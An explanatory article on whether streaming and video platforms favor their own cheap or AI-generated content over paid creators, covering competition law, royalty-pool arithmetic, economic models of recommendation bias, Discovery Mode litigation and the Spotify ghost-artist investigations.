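# Platforms favoring their own AI-generated content over paid creators

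## What does it mean for a platform to favor its own AI content?

Streaming services, video sites and online marketplaces depend on work that other people supply, such as a musician's track or a workshop's lamp. Some platforms also show the same audience work that they own or buy in cheaply. A platform favors its own content when it ranks that content above comparable work from outsiders. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing. Generative AI, meaning software that produces music, video, images or text on request, makes this matter more because a platform can now fill a catalogue at very little cost per item, without owing anyone a payment for each play.

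The clearest case would be a music service that generates its own tracks with AI, owns them outright and puts them first on its own playlists. As of December 2026, this is mostly a concern about the future. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warned video platforms against promoting their own entirely AI-generated content in its *Avis relatif au fonctionnement de la concurrence* (2026), but described the practice as something that might come in time.

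Cheap house content, biased ranking and AI production all exist already, though mostly in different places. Cheap house content is at the center of the disputes over "ghost artists" on the music service Spotify, where profiles under made-up names carry music commissioned or bought in bulk. Biased ranking has a well-known precedent outside music. In 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, issued a prohibition decision against Google over its shopping-comparison service, and Bougette and Marty, of the Université Côte d'Azur, cite the decision as an example of action against self-preferencing. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, reported that Spotify had taken 50 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, on top of 75 million tracks it had deleted earlier in the year. But outsiders can upload AI music too, so a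 large volume of it does not show that the service owns any.

### The two roles of a platform

A platform can play two roles. As an intermediary, it hosts other people's work, matches it with an audience, and keeps part of the money. It may also own, or have bought on cheap terms, some of the work that competes for the same audience. The OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a background note for competition officials, treats this combination as an inherent conflict of interest. During the 2020 presidential primaries, US senator Elizabeth Warren said that a company may be the umpire or may "have a team in the game", but not both at once, a slogan quoted in a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE).

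Many ordinary businesses sell their own products alongside other companies' products. A supermarket stocks branded cereal beside its own and decides how to arrange the shelves. Online, the arrangement affects people's choices to a different degree, which depends on how they find things.

Search leaves the user the most control. Someone who types "rain sounds" picks from a very long list, usually without scrolling far, so the order matters a great deal. On a playlist, the listener chooses the playlist and an editor or an algorithm chooses the tracks. Autoplay leaves the user less control because the software starts another item when one ends, and the user has to act to refuse it. A feed of short videos may start playing as soon as the user opens the app, before they request anything.

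After an inquiry into online video, the Autorité de la concurrence concluded that recommendation algorithms largely determine what people see, and that videos must be seen before they can compete. The algorithm selects the items each user chooses from. The inquiry covered free video platforms in France, such as YouTube and TikTok, but not paid services, so its findings do not automatically apply to music subscriptions. But a playlist also limits what a listener chooses from, by narrowing millions of tracks to a hundred.

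A platform can also withhold recommendations. Spotify's October action, as Houghton describes it, was in addition to deletions, which suggests that a track can stay on the service while the software stops recommending it. That might be a nuisance for a well-known singer whose fans search for her by name, but it is close to disappearing for an anonymous maker of background music.

Users cannot easily see any of this. The OECD note points out that people rely on rankings and ratings to sort through many options, and may reasonably assume a ranking reflects relevance when it partly reflects the platform's commercial interest. The platform has a reason to rank honestly, since poor recommendations drive people away, but also a reason to prefer whatever earns it more. These incentives probably agree most of the time. The problem arises when they conflict and users would hardly notice the difference.

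### Four kinds of content on one playlist

Sleep music is a good example of this. Suppose a streaming service has a playlist called Sleep, with a hundred quiet tracks that play one after another while the listener dozes off, without choosing any of them individually. Four of the hundred tracks have the following histories.

| Track | Who made it | Who collects when it plays | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|---|
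| "Rain on Glass" | The service, with an AI music generator | Nobody outside the service | House AI content |
| "Slow Harbor" | A session pianist, for a flat fee | Nobody outside the service | Human-made house content |
| "Pillow Static" | An outsider, with an AI music generator | The outsider | Third-party AI content |
| "Lullaby in D" | A harpist on a small label, which paid the service for the slot | The harpist and her label | Paid promotion of outside work |

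A half-asleep listener could not tell which category each of these four tracks belongs to, and people debating the issue in public often confuse the categories too. All four might carry an unfamiliar artist name. Two involve AI and two belong to the service, but only "Rain on Glass" fits both descriptions.

House content is content that a platform owns, or that it has commissioned or licensed for less than its usual payout. Ownership is the clearest form, but suppose the pianist had kept her rights to "Slow Harbor" and agreed to accept half the normal royalty. The service would still save money each time it played her track in place of one that earned the full royalty. Self-preferencing is usually defined as a platform favoring a product it owns. The economist Peter Ormosi has argued that this definition may be too narrow because, according to a summary of his argument, similar strategies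 can be profitable without ownership.

"Slow Harbor" is also royalty-free for the service, meaning the service can use the track without paying for each play. The pianist received a single payment. Whether that payment was fair is a separate question from whether the service then promoted her recording over the harpist's.

The maker of "Pillow Static", by contrast, collects the payout himself, exactly as a cellist would, so the service saves no royalty by choosing him over the cellist. That is true even though he may have generated several hundred similar tracks in a week and listeners may find them worthless. Much of the anger about AI "slop", the common name for low-grade AI material made in bulk, concerns this kind of upload. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop, describes TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram as funding it through their creator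 payment programs while developing their own AI creation tools. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) explains that platforms reward watch time, clicks and shares regardless of how an item was made. It cites statements by YouTube that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's reach and by Spotify that responsible disclosure is no reason to rank a track lower. Spotify's later removal of 50 million tracks from recommendations is consistent with that statement if it targeted bulk junk, whether made by people or AI. A flood of third-party AI content can still hurt human musicians badly, but it isn't favoritism toward the platform's own work.

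"Lullaby in D" is a human work owned by an outsider, and the service profits from the placement fee. Video platforms sell similar placements. The Autorité de la concurrence describes "promoted" videos, for which a creator or business partner pays to get a better ranking. The usual complaint is about disclosure, because a listener may mistake a paid placement for an honest recommendation. Paid placement is harder to distinguish from favoring house content when a label accepts a lower royalty instead of paying cash. The service has then both sold a slot and acquired a cheaper track, and a careful critic would have to say which of the two they object to.

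AI tools that a platform offers its users are harder to classify. *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Spotify is considering charging four to five dollars a month for a tool that makes AI covers and remixes. When a subscriber makes a remix with such a tool, the platform's software produces the recording, but the category depends on ownership and payment. The remix is third-party AI content if outsiders own it and collect the normal payout, and house AI content if the terms give the platform the rights or a lower rate. In either case, the platform might promote such remixes to sell the tool, which would also be a kind of favoritism, though more toward its software than its catalogue.

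### Self-preferencing, dominance and foreclosure

Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own products or content better than comparable ones from outsiders who depend on it. Ranking a good track above a bad one isn't self-preferencing, even if the platform owns the good one. Dependence matters because outsiders who could reach their audience without the platform would have little to complain about.

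The word "favor" is neutral here. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) explain how the EU treaty's ban on abuse of dominance applies to conduct that shuts out rivals. They note that companies commonly treat their own products better, and that no general rule makes this a competition problem, even for a dominant company. It can become one in particular situations, especially when a company uses its strength in one market to advance its products in another.

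In EU law, a company is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of competitors, customers and, ultimately, consumers. Market power comes in degrees, but a company is either dominant in a given market or it isn't. Market share is the usual starting point for deciding. The European Commission treats a very large share held over a sustained period, in particular 50 percent or more, as evidence of dominance in all but exceptional cases. It considers dominance generally unlikely below 40 percent, with exceptions, for example where customers depend on the company. A company can also be dominant as a buyer, which is relevant to musicians and video makers because they deal with platforms mainly as suppliers.

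Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of customers or inputs, or weakening their ability to compete, even if they don't go bankrupt. The Commission uses the phrase "exclusionary effects", which covers pushing competitors to the margins, limiting their growth, and making it harder for them to enter a market or stay in it. On the invented service, the harpist might remain in the catalogue, and anyone could find her by typing her name. But if she no longer appeared on any playlist, she would reach almost no new listeners, and she might stop recording after a year or two. That could amount to foreclosure if enough musicians were in her position, even though the service had deleted nothing.

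### The four facts a complaint would need

Somebody who accuses a platform of favoring its own AI content has to establish four facts, and each can fail separately.

The content has to be the platform's own. On the Sleep playlist, "Rain on Glass" and "Slow Harbor" qualify, but "Pillow Static" does not, no matter how artificial it sounds. Ownership is often hard to establish because an artist name doesn't show the contract behind it. The harpist can hear that a track is dull, but not who owns it or what the service pays when it plays.

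The platform also has to rank that content higher than its merits explain. A first-place ranking is weak evidence of this on its own. If people who play "Rain on Glass" return to it every night, it may have earned its position, and a rule that forced the service to move it down would not help them. Writing for the Centre for Competition Policy (2023), Ormosi noted that a platform that shows inferior outside products less prominently could technically break a ban on self-preferencing and still benefit consumers, and that an unbiased ranking might reasonably include objective measures of quality. Those measures can be unreliable for sleep music. A listener who has fallen asleep skips nothing, so almost any quiet track will look successful in data on completed plays. The service could rely on that data in good faith and still be wrong about what people would choose if they were awake.

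The placement also has to displace comparable outside work. In a playlist of a hundred tracks, each house track takes a slot that an outside track could have had. A new playlist made up entirely of house tracks might displace nothing if people listen to it in addition to everything they played before. "Rain on Glass" is clearly comparable to another piano-and-rain recording and perhaps to the harpist's music, but hardly to a dance single. An endless feed has no fixed slots, so the measure there would be the viewing time that moves from outside work to the platform's own.

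Finally, the platform needs enough power for the displacement to matter. If a service with a small share of the audience filled its Sleep playlist with its own recordings, the harpist would lose a little income and find her listeners elsewhere. Moving gets harder as one platform gains more of the audience. The Autorité de la concurrence found that creators in French online video often have one main platform that holds most of their public, and that a creator who shifts to another has to build that public again. Many publish on several platforms at once, and the authority took this as a sign that the platforms complement one another more than they compete. Similarly, a harpist whose listeners nearly all use one service could upload to five others and still lose most of her income if that service dropped her from Sleep.

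## When does steering listeners to its own content save a platform money?

When a streaming service replaces a harpist's track on its Sleep playlist with its own AI-generated track, "Rain on Glass," the harpist loses income, but the service may not save any money. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever track plays, and most of that fee goes into the royalty pool, the share of revenue set aside for rights holders. Whether the swap lowers the service's payout depends on how the pool treats plays of the service's own tracks.

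### Pro-rata payout

*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026), an economic analysis of payout rules, describes two rules that streaming services commonly use. Under pro-rata payout, a rights holder's share of the pool equals its share of all streams, a stream being one play of a track:

payment = royalty pool × the rights holder's streams ÷ all streams

Nobody sets the payment per stream in advance. If subscribers play twice as many tracks in a month for the same fee, each play earns half as much.

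An imaginary service has 10 million subscribers who each pay €10 a month, so its monthly revenue is €100 million. It puts 70 percent of this, €70 million, into the pool. That share is roughly realistic, since Spotify reported a gross margin of 33.1 percent for the last quarter of 2025, meaning royalties and other direct costs took about two thirds of revenue. Subscribers play 20 billion tracks in the month, so each stream earns €0.0035, and an ambient musician with 20 million streams receives €70,000.

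Now the service promotes its own tracks until they make up 10 percent of all streams. Total listening stays the same, so outside musicians together lose 2 billion streams. The ambient musician is hit especially hard, dropping from 20 million streams to 10 million. How much the service gains depends on how it treats the streams of its own tracks.

| How house streams are treated | Service saves | Rate per outside stream | Ambient musician receives |
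|---|---|---|---|
| They count in the pool, and the service keeps their share | €7 million | €0.0035 | €35,000 |
| They count in the pool, at half the usual rate | €3.5 million | €0.0035 | €35,000 |
| They are left out, and the pool stays at €70 million | Nothing | about €0.0039 | about €38,900 |

If streams of the service's own tracks count toward the royalty pool and the service keeps their share, it collects a tenth of the pool, as a record label would. The half-rate row covers the case of a pianist who keeps her rights and accepts half the usual royalty.

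Leaving house tracks out of the pool removes the saving, because the service still pays out €70 million, now divided among 18 billion streams. Outside musicians as a group lose nothing, and any of them who lost less than a tenth of their streams earns more than before. A pop singer whose fans never open a sleep playlist earns about 11 percent more. The ambient musician lost half of his streams and €35,000 with them, and he recovers only €3,900 from the higher rate. So steering can badly hurt one kind of musician even when the platform makes no money from it, and the rest of the industry may have little reason to object.

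House tracks can also cost outside musicians money without displacing any of their plays, because the pool is a fixed sum and extra plays of anyone's tracks reduce everyone else's share. Suppose people listen to the house tracks on top of everything they played before, raising total streams from 20 billion to 22 billion. If the house streams count, the rate per stream falls to about €0.0032. The ambient musician still has his 20 million streams but now receives about €63,600, and the service keeps about €6.4 million.

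These figures leave out the cost of making the tracks, which AI can lower. Suppose the service pays a session pianist €1,000 for a recording and keeps the full payout on it. At €0.0035 a stream, the service recovers that cost after about 286,000 plays. It would recover the cost of a €1 generated track after about 286. The service could then afford house tracks for playlists too small to justify hiring anyone. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025. If tracks that cost nothing per play replaced tracks that account for 1 percent of those payouts, and Spotify kept the money, it would save roughly $110 million a year. This example only illustrates the scale and is not a claim about what Spotify does.

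### What the contracts change

Real services don't have one pool with one percentage. In its annual report for 2025, Spotify says that what it owes depends on variables including the country, the subscription tier, that tier's revenue, the number of users and the ratio of free to paying users. Each licensor negotiates its own terms, and several kinds of clause limit how much steering can save.

A label can ask for the greater of two amounts, for example a share of revenue or a fixed sum per subscriber. Suppose the labels on the imaginary service have together secured a minimum of €6 per subscriber, or €60 million. With house tracks at 10 percent of streams, the revenue share is still €63 million, so the minimum has no effect and the service keeps its €7 million. Once house tracks pass about 14 percent of streams, the minimum applies and further steering saves nothing more. At 20 percent,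 the revenue share would be €56 million, but the service must still pay €60 million, so it saves €10 million instead of €14 million.

That protection works only if the minimum is a fixed amount. If the contract multiplies the €6 by the labels' share of all streams, house tracks with 20 percent of streams cut the minimum to €48 million, and it never applies. The clause defining which streams count toward the total can therefore matter more than the headline percentage. A label that wants protection from the service's own music would insist on excluding house streams from that total.

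Minimum guarantees, which a service owes a licensor however little its music earns, can limit the savings. Spotify estimated its future commitments under license agreements at €2.7 billion at the end of 2025, and cautioned that these don't always follow its revenue or the number of works people use. If a label has a guarantee of €12 million and its plays would earn €14 million, steering away €3 million worth of plays saves the service only €2 million.

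Some of Spotify's license agreements also contain anti-steering clauses, which generally bar a service from shifting plays away from a licensor to save money. Some include "most favored nations" clauses, which require a licensor's main terms to be at least as good as those of similar licensors. Such a clause probably does little to stop a platform from favoring its own cheap music, since a supplier who accepts half the usual royalty isn't getting better terms than other licensors. A label might argue that prominent placement is a better term, though that would depend on the clause's wording.

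The licensors with the most bargaining power are the most likely to have won such clauses. Universal, Sony, Warner and Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels, supplied about 72 percent of the label-delivered audio streams on Spotify in 2025. A service that wanted to save money would therefore probably find it easiest to steer listeners away from musicians outside those four groups. Makers of sleep and study music are often outside them.

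A service can also lower its royalty bill without changing its playlists. In the United States, the Copyright Royalty Board sets what streaming services pay songwriters and publishers for reproducing their songs, and its current rules allow a lower rate when a service bundles music with other products. In 2024 Spotify began treating its US Premium subscription, which includes some audiobook listening, as a bundle. Boles (2026), in *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*, reports a trade columnist's estimate that the change saved the company about $592 million over roughly two and a half years. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects these royalties, sued in 2024. A ruling described in Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026) left Spotify's bundle treatment in place for now, but part of the dispute continues. Compared with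 the $110 million in the illustration above, the estimate suggests that how revenue is defined may matter to a service as much as what it plays.

### User-centric payout and Spotify's 2024 rules

Under user-centric payout, the service divides each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber played, so it can earn money from house tracks only through the subscribers who play them. Suppose Anna and Ben each put €7 into the pool. Anna leaves a sleep playlist running every night and plays 900 tracks a month, half of them house tracks. Ben plays 100 tracks, all by one harpist. If house streams count and the service keeps their share, then under pro-rata payout it has 450 of the 1,000 streams and keeps €6.30, while the harpist receives €1.40. Under user-centric payout, the service keeps half of Anna's €7, or €3.50, and the harpist receives all of Ben's €7.

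In this example, steering saves the service more under pro-rata payout than under user-centric payout because Anna listens so much. Background music runs for hours, and pro-rata payout gives heavy listeners more weight than their fees would. If house tracks appealed mostly to people who listened very little, steering would save more under user-centric payout.

Data from a French streaming service support the same conclusion. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) summarizes an analysis of 427 million streams by more than 140,000 users over six months. Compared with pro-rata payout, the user-centric rule shifted money from streams in curated selections to streams that listeners had chosen themselves. It also reduced the effect of possible bias in the curated selections.

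Economists have shown that artists and the platform can both do better under pro-rata payout than under user-centric payout, even though light listeners then subsidize heavy ones. For instance, the user-centric rule might leave the platform unprofitable if an artist is extremely popular with heavy listeners. Under either rule, the platform still has a reason to steer listeners to its own tracks if those tracks count toward payouts, because it would keep part of each steered listener's fee.

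Pro-rata payout also attracts fraud. At €0.0035 a stream, a fake account that plays 10,000 tracks in a month draws €35 from the pool on a €10 subscription. Under user-centric payout, it could draw at most the €7 its own subscription added to the pool.

Spotify changed its payout rules in 2024, partly in response to such abuse. Since then, a track has needed at least 1,000 streams over twelve months to earn recording royalties. The threshold doesn't save Spotify royalties, because the money that would have gone to smaller tracks stays in the pool for the others. But it makes steering more costly for very small artists. A track that falls from 1,100 streams a year to 900 loses its whole payout, about €4 at the rate in the example. An ambient musician with two hundred such tracks would lose several hundred euros a year.

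Spotify also announced that it would value "functional noise", such as static or recordings of rain, at a fraction of the rate for music. If all 2 billion house streams on the imaginary service were noise and each counted as one fifth of a stream, the service's share of the pool would fall from €7 million to about €1.5 million. Deezer, a French rival, went further and kept its own noise tracks out of the pool. Neither rule applies to "Rain on Glass" if the service classes it as music, and a few piano notes over the rain may be enough to earn the full rate.

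### Why the threat to steer lowers royalties

The examples so far take royalty rates as given, but a service that can steer also has a way to push the rates down. Bourreau and Gaudin (2018), in *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias*, built an economic model to show how. It has one streaming service with no competitors and two suppliers of music, A and B, which each charge the service a price per play. Subscribers pay a flat fee, *P*. They all listen for the same amount of time but differ in taste, so a subscriber of type *x* would ideally get a share *x* of their music from A and the rest from B. The types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The service knows each person's taste and recommends a mix with a share ρ from A, which the subscriber then plays. A month of the service is worth

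v − t(ρ − x)² − P

to the subscriber, where *v* is the value of a perfectly matched month and *t* measures how much a mismatch bothers people. They subscribe as long as the result isn't negative. A recommendation is biased if ρ differs from *x*.

The suppliers set their prices first, then the service chooses its fee and recommendations, and finally people decide whether to subscribe. Suppose that *v* is €12 and *t* is €5, and that filling a subscriber's whole month with A's music costs the service €2.50 less than filling it with B's. With a price gap of Δ, the most profitable policy is to raise A's share of each subscriber's listening by Δ/(Δ + 2t) above the share they would like, up to a maximum of 100%. In this example, the increase is 20 percentage points. The service has to lower its fee by 20 cents, to €11.80, to keep subscribers who would prefer less of A's music. It saves an average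 of 45 cents per subscriber in royalties, for a net gain of 25 cents.

The suppliers can foresee this when they set their prices. If the service always recommended the ideal mix, A and B would each get half of all listening whatever they charged, so each could charge *v*, the maximum the model allows, and the service would keep nothing. Once the service can steer, a supplier that charges more than its rival loses plays. When the two prices are equal, a supplier that raises its price slightly gains half of the increase, because it supplies half of the listening, but loses plays worth *r*/2*t* times the increase, where *r* is its current price. The gain and the loss balance when *r* equals *t*. With these numbers, both suppliers charge €5 instead of €12, and the service keeps €7 per subscriber.

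At equal prices the service has no reason to bias its recommendations, so every subscriber gets the mix they like. Someone who examined the recommendations would find them fair, but the suppliers have still lost more than half of their income because the service could steer subscribers. The threat fails only if people are so particular about their music that *t* exceeds *v*, in which case the suppliers keep all of their income.

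Bourreau and Gaudin also consider a service that owns supplier A and so pays no royalties on A's music. The service then biases its recommendations instead of only threatening to. With the same numbers, every subscriber gets up to 50 percentage points more of A's music than they would choose. B doubles its price to €10 but keeps only an eighth of the listening, so its income falls from €2.50 per subscriber to €1.25. Subscribers gain a little on average, because the fee falls to €10.75 and people who already liked A's music get the discount without hearing much that they wouldn't have chosen.

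The service gains nothing from the merger in this case. Its profit afterwards is €9.50 per subscriber, the same as it and A earned in total before the merger, so it would have to give A's owners the whole benefit to persuade them to sell. Buying A is profitable only if *v* is less than 2*t*. This part of the result may not carry over to AI, because a service that could generate an acceptable substitute for A's music wouldn't need to buy A and would keep the additional €2.50 minus the cost of generating the tracks.

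How far these results apply to a real service depends on how realistic it is to assume a price per play. Bourreau and Gaudin defend the assumption as a reasonable approximation, citing leaked contracts, including a 2011 agreement between Spotify and Sony, which showed that services may pay by the play. Pro-rata payout creates much the same incentive if house streams count toward the pool and the service keeps their share, because each play moved to a house track then saves the service €0.0035. If house streams stay out of the pool, a play of a house track costs the service as much as any other, so the motive in the model disappears.

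The model also leaves out rival services that an annoyed subscriber could switch to, which probably makes steering look easier than it is. Bourreau and Gaudin do let subscribers ignore the recommendations and search for music themselves, which takes some effort. If a subscriber would pay only 5 cents to avoid that effort, the service in the example can bias the mix by at most 10 percentage points, half as much as before. Searching takes far more effort for someone playing music to sleep than for someone choosing music for a party, so the service has the most freedom to steer in background playlists.

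There is some direct evidence that services can steer listeners. In 2014 the US online radio company Pandora agreed to play more of Merlin's recordings in return for lower royalty rates. Pandora also ran experiments in which it played particular owners' music more or less often, and total listening time hardly changed. That fits a low value of *t*, at least for radio. Pandora presented this evidence in a royalty-rate proceeding, where it had an interest in showing that it could steer.

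### Discovery Mode

Spotify's Discovery Mode program offers labels and artists a version of the Pandora deal without a separate negotiation. An artist or label picks songs to prioritize, and Spotify's software takes that choice into account when it assembles personalized playlists. Spotify pays a lower royalty on the streams from the promotion. If the discount were 30 percent, and discounted streams made up a tenth of all listening on the imaginary service, the service would save €2.1 million in the month. An enrolled artist would need about 43 percent more streams from those playlists to earn the same as before.

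An enrolled label in effect pays for placement with a lower royalty instead of cash. Enrollment is voluntary, although labels may have less choice than it appears.

Gambato and Sandrini (2025), in *Dance to My Tune!*, modeled Discovery Mode with one platform and two competing labels. Listeners in the model either put effort into choosing music or let the platform pick background music for them. When the platform biases its picks too far from their tastes, listeners put more effort into choosing for themselves. The service is then worth less to them, and the platform has to lower its fee. Discovery Mode gives the platform a discount that makes a larger bias worthwhile.

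Whether a label benefits from enrolling depends on what the platform was doing beforehand. If the platform would otherwise have recommended music honestly, the promoted label gets plays it wouldn't have had, and both the label and the platform profit. If the platform was already favoring the cheaper label, that label gets no extra plays by enrolling. But its rival could now offer a discount large enough to reverse the favoritism, so the cheaper label enrolls anyway and accepts less money for plays it already had. In this case the platform gains at the expense of the small labels that the program is supposed to help. In both cases listeners have to work harder to find what they like, which Gambato and Sandrini count as a loss for the market as a whole.

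The litigation over Discovery Mode has so far been about whether Spotify deceived listeners. In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, filed a proposed class action against the company in a federal court in New York on behalf of subscribers. Her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), alleges that Spotify revived payola, the practice of taking undisclosed payments to promote songs, while marketing its playlists as personal recommendations. Spotify called the case "nonsense".

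Legal Newsline reported that Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to arbitration on April 30, 2026, because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use when she opened her account. He also dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so she can't bring them again. Posts online later claimed that subscribers could collect $500 each. Levine (2026), in *Spotify Payola Class Action*, checked the claim in July and found no class action, settlement or payout. The figure resembles one on a sign-up page where the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow told Spotify users they might be entitled to $500 or more. The firm had closed the page to new clients by June 2026.

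The judge did not decide whether Discovery Mode misleads anyone. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton has opened an investigation into whether Spotify and other services take payments to promote certain artists. The investigation could settle more than the private case did, since Spotify's terms of use don't require arbitration for a state investigation. Even a finding of deception would not show whether the program harms competing musicians.

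### Advertising and fixed fees

On an ad-funded video platform, the incentive is more direct. YouTube's standard terms give a creator 55 percent of the ad revenue from an ordinary video. If a video brings in €1,000, the creator receives €550 and YouTube keeps €450. If the same viewers watched a video that YouTube owned, and the ads earned as much, YouTube would keep the full €1,000. This €550 gain doesn't depend on any clause about pools or counting. YouTube would still make more money if its own video earned less from ads, as long as it earned more than €450 and cost almost nothing to make.

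The terms for Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos, are closer to those of a music service. YouTube pools the revenue from ads that run between the videos, allocates part of it to creators according to their views, and pays them 45 percent of what it allocates. It therefore keeps a larger share than on ordinary videos and would gain less by replacing a creator's Short with its own: €450 on €1,000 of allocated revenue. As in music, YouTube's own Shorts would also dilute the creators' pool only if their views counted in the allocation.

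In both formats, the calculation assumes that viewers stay and that advertisers are willing to appear beside the platform's videos. A feed full of the platform's own cheap AI content could drive both away. Advertising income falls as soon as people watch less, whereas a mildly bored subscriber keeps paying until they cancel. So an ad-funded platform has more to gain from each view it steers, but may also lose income sooner after a bad recommendation.

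Services that license content for a fixed sum have no such immediate motive. Netflix licenses most outside shows this way, so it pays nothing extra if another million people watch one. Drugov and Jeon (2026) show in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* that a platform can still have a reason to steer, because it has to renegotiate when the license runs out. In their model, a platform offers its own content and one outside supplier's, and subscribers learn what suits them partly from its recommendations. If the platform steers people toward its own shows now, more of them will believe those shows suit them better. The platform would then lose less without the supplier, so it can offer less when they renegotiate.

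The platform may also favor an outside supplier's content over its own when the supplier's is better. It can charge a higher subscription price if people expect to enjoy the whole catalogue, and recommending whichever content has the better reputation raises that expectation. Drugov and Jeon find that the platform is more likely to favor the supplier when it has strong bargaining power, because it then keeps more of what subscribers will pay for the full catalogue and depends less on being able to do without the supplier. The platform becomes more likely to favor its own content as that content improves.

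## What did the ghost-artist disputes establish?

Outsiders have examined Spotify more closely than any other service for signs that it steers listeners toward cheaper music. Since 2016, reporters have asked whether the company fills its mood playlists with tracks by ghost artists because those tracks cost it less. The evidence comes almost entirely from journalists, who have used public registers, internal messages and many anonymous interviews. It is much stronger on who made the music than on why Spotify's editors chose it.

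### The first allegations and Spotify's denial

In August 2016, the trade publication Music Business Worldwide reported in *Spotify is making its own records… and putting them on playlists* that Spotify was paying producers a flat fee, plus studio costs, to record instrumental tracks in styles such as jazz and peaceful piano. Spotify reportedly kept the master rights (the copyright in the recordings) and put the tracks on its own playlists under invented artist names. The reporters relied on anonymous sources and named no artists. They knew of five such tracks with more than 500,000 streams each, and understood that Spotify regarded the project as an experiment that let it control the sound of its playlists. If they were right, these tracks were house content in the strictest sense, because Spotify owned them.

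Spotify declined to comment at the time. In July 2017, after the magazine Vulture repeated the claim, a spokesperson called it "categorically untrue, full stop." The spokesperson said that Spotify had never created fake artists, that it owned no rights, and that it paid royalties on every track. Music Business Worldwide responded by publishing a list of 50 artist names that had little or no presence outside Spotify. Together they had about 520 million streams, worth more than $3 million at typical payout rates. Unnamed music executives told the site that some of the people behind the names accepted very low margins. Spotify would not say what rate it paid them or why its editors picked their tracks so often.

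Spotify denied creating or owning the music, but this did not rule out an arrangement in which outside companies supplied cheap tracks under pseudonyms and Spotify's editors favored them. Spotify didn't dispute that the names were pseudonyms. *Spotify is accused of creating fake artists* (MPR News, 2017) reports that a spokesperson told NPR the artists "clearly do exist", and people at the company compared them to J.K. Rowling publishing crime novels as Robert Galbraith.

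The publicity did not harm the 50 names. By 2019 they had a combined 2.85 billion streams, according to *Ever get the feeling you've been cheated?*, a follow-up written nearly two years after the list came out.

### Who was behind the names

To receive royalties, songwriters have to register their songs with a collecting society, which collects and distributes the money. Some societies let the public search their registers, and in 2017 readers and reporters looked up the listed tracks in the database of BMI, an American society. According to Music Business Worldwide's *So… who's actually behind Spotify's fake artists?*, songs by "Deep Watch", "Karin Borg" and several other fictional artists on the list were written by Andreas Romdhane and Josef Svedlund, a production duo in Stockholm who had worked with Kelly Clarkson and Westlife.

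The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter applied the same method on a larger scale in 2022. It obtained a list of 830 artist names linked to Firefly Entertainment, a small record company in Karlstad, and found at least 495 of them on 100 of the several thousand playlists that Spotify runs. The reporters then checked the register of STIM, the Swedish collecting society, and found that 20 songwriters had created the music released under more than 500 of the names. One composer's music appeared under 62 names and reached 7.7 million listeners a month. Music Business Worldwide's *Remember Spotify's fake artists?* reports that Firefly's annual revenue had grown tenfold in three years, to about $7 million.

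The songwriter registry entries are the firmest evidence because anyone can check them. They establish that a few dozen people at most were behind hundreds of profiles on Spotify's own playlists. They don't show what Spotify paid Firefly or why an editor chose a track. Dagens Nyheter reported a close personal relationship between one of Firefly's founders and a former Spotify executive who was responsible for the service's playlists until 2019. Firefly's chief executive denied any connection that could affect playlists, and the newspaper had no contract or internal message that proved otherwise.

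In the same week another Swedish paper, Svenska Dagbladet, reported that Spotify itself had commissioned the musician Christer Sandelin in 2015 to make instrumental music for its chillout playlists. The report supports the original 2016 story and is hard to reconcile with the 2017 denial, but it doesn't establish who owned the recordings. Sandelin later ran his own label, Chillmi, whose 2,500 songs had reached 2.5 billion streams.

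Dagens Nyheter returned to the subject in March 2024 with a report on one composer, Johan Röhr. He had released more than 2,700 songs under at least 656 artist names, and their total of about 15 billion streams put him among the 100 most-streamed artists in Spotify's history. His songs were on at least 144 of Spotify's official playlists. His label, Overtone Studios, belongs to Epidemic Sound, a Stockholm stock-music supplier. The label's chief executive confirmed the pseudonyms, called Röhr a pioneer of mood music, and said the label had since greatly reduced the number of profiles that actively publish.

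Röhr's accounts suggest that ghost musicians are not always exploited. His company took in about $3.1 million in 2022, all from royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This 'secret' composer is behind 650 fake artists on Spotify*. Some of that may have come from songs he wrote for well-known Swedish singers, but his income rose steeply only as the mood-music profiles spread.

### Perfect Fit Content

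The question of motive stayed open until December 2024, when the American journalist Liz Pelly published an investigation in Harper's Magazine. She described Perfect Fit Content (PFC), an internal program that Spotify had introduced to its playlist editors in 2017. Her book *Mood Machine*, published a few weeks later, drew on internal company messages and more than one hundred interviews with music-industry insiders, former Spotify employees and musicians.

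By her account, the program begins with production companies, which commission the kind of stock music played behind advertisements and television programs. She told the Arizona public radio station KJZZ, in *If you think Spotify was designed to be a music platform* (2025), that Spotify had a list of such companies that supplied tracks at a lower royalty rate. Epidemic Sound and Firefly were both on it. Firefly's inclusion connects the program to the names that Dagens Nyheter had found two years earlier without knowing that PFC existed.

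The production company then hires musicians. A jazz player told Pelly that he prepared by listening to playlists full of this kind of music, sketched similar pieces, and recorded a batch of them with a few colleagues in one session. The musicians usually get an up-front payment and no public credit, and they rarely get a share of the royalties, Pelly told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Most of those she spoke to did not know what happened to their tracks after they handed them over. Röhr's royalties suggest that terms differed a good deal between suppliers, or between a label's star composer and a session player.

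The production company then licenses the tracks to Spotify under invented names, often with invented biographies. Spotify pays the company less per stream than it would pay an ordinary label, so it saves money as long as those streams count toward the payout.

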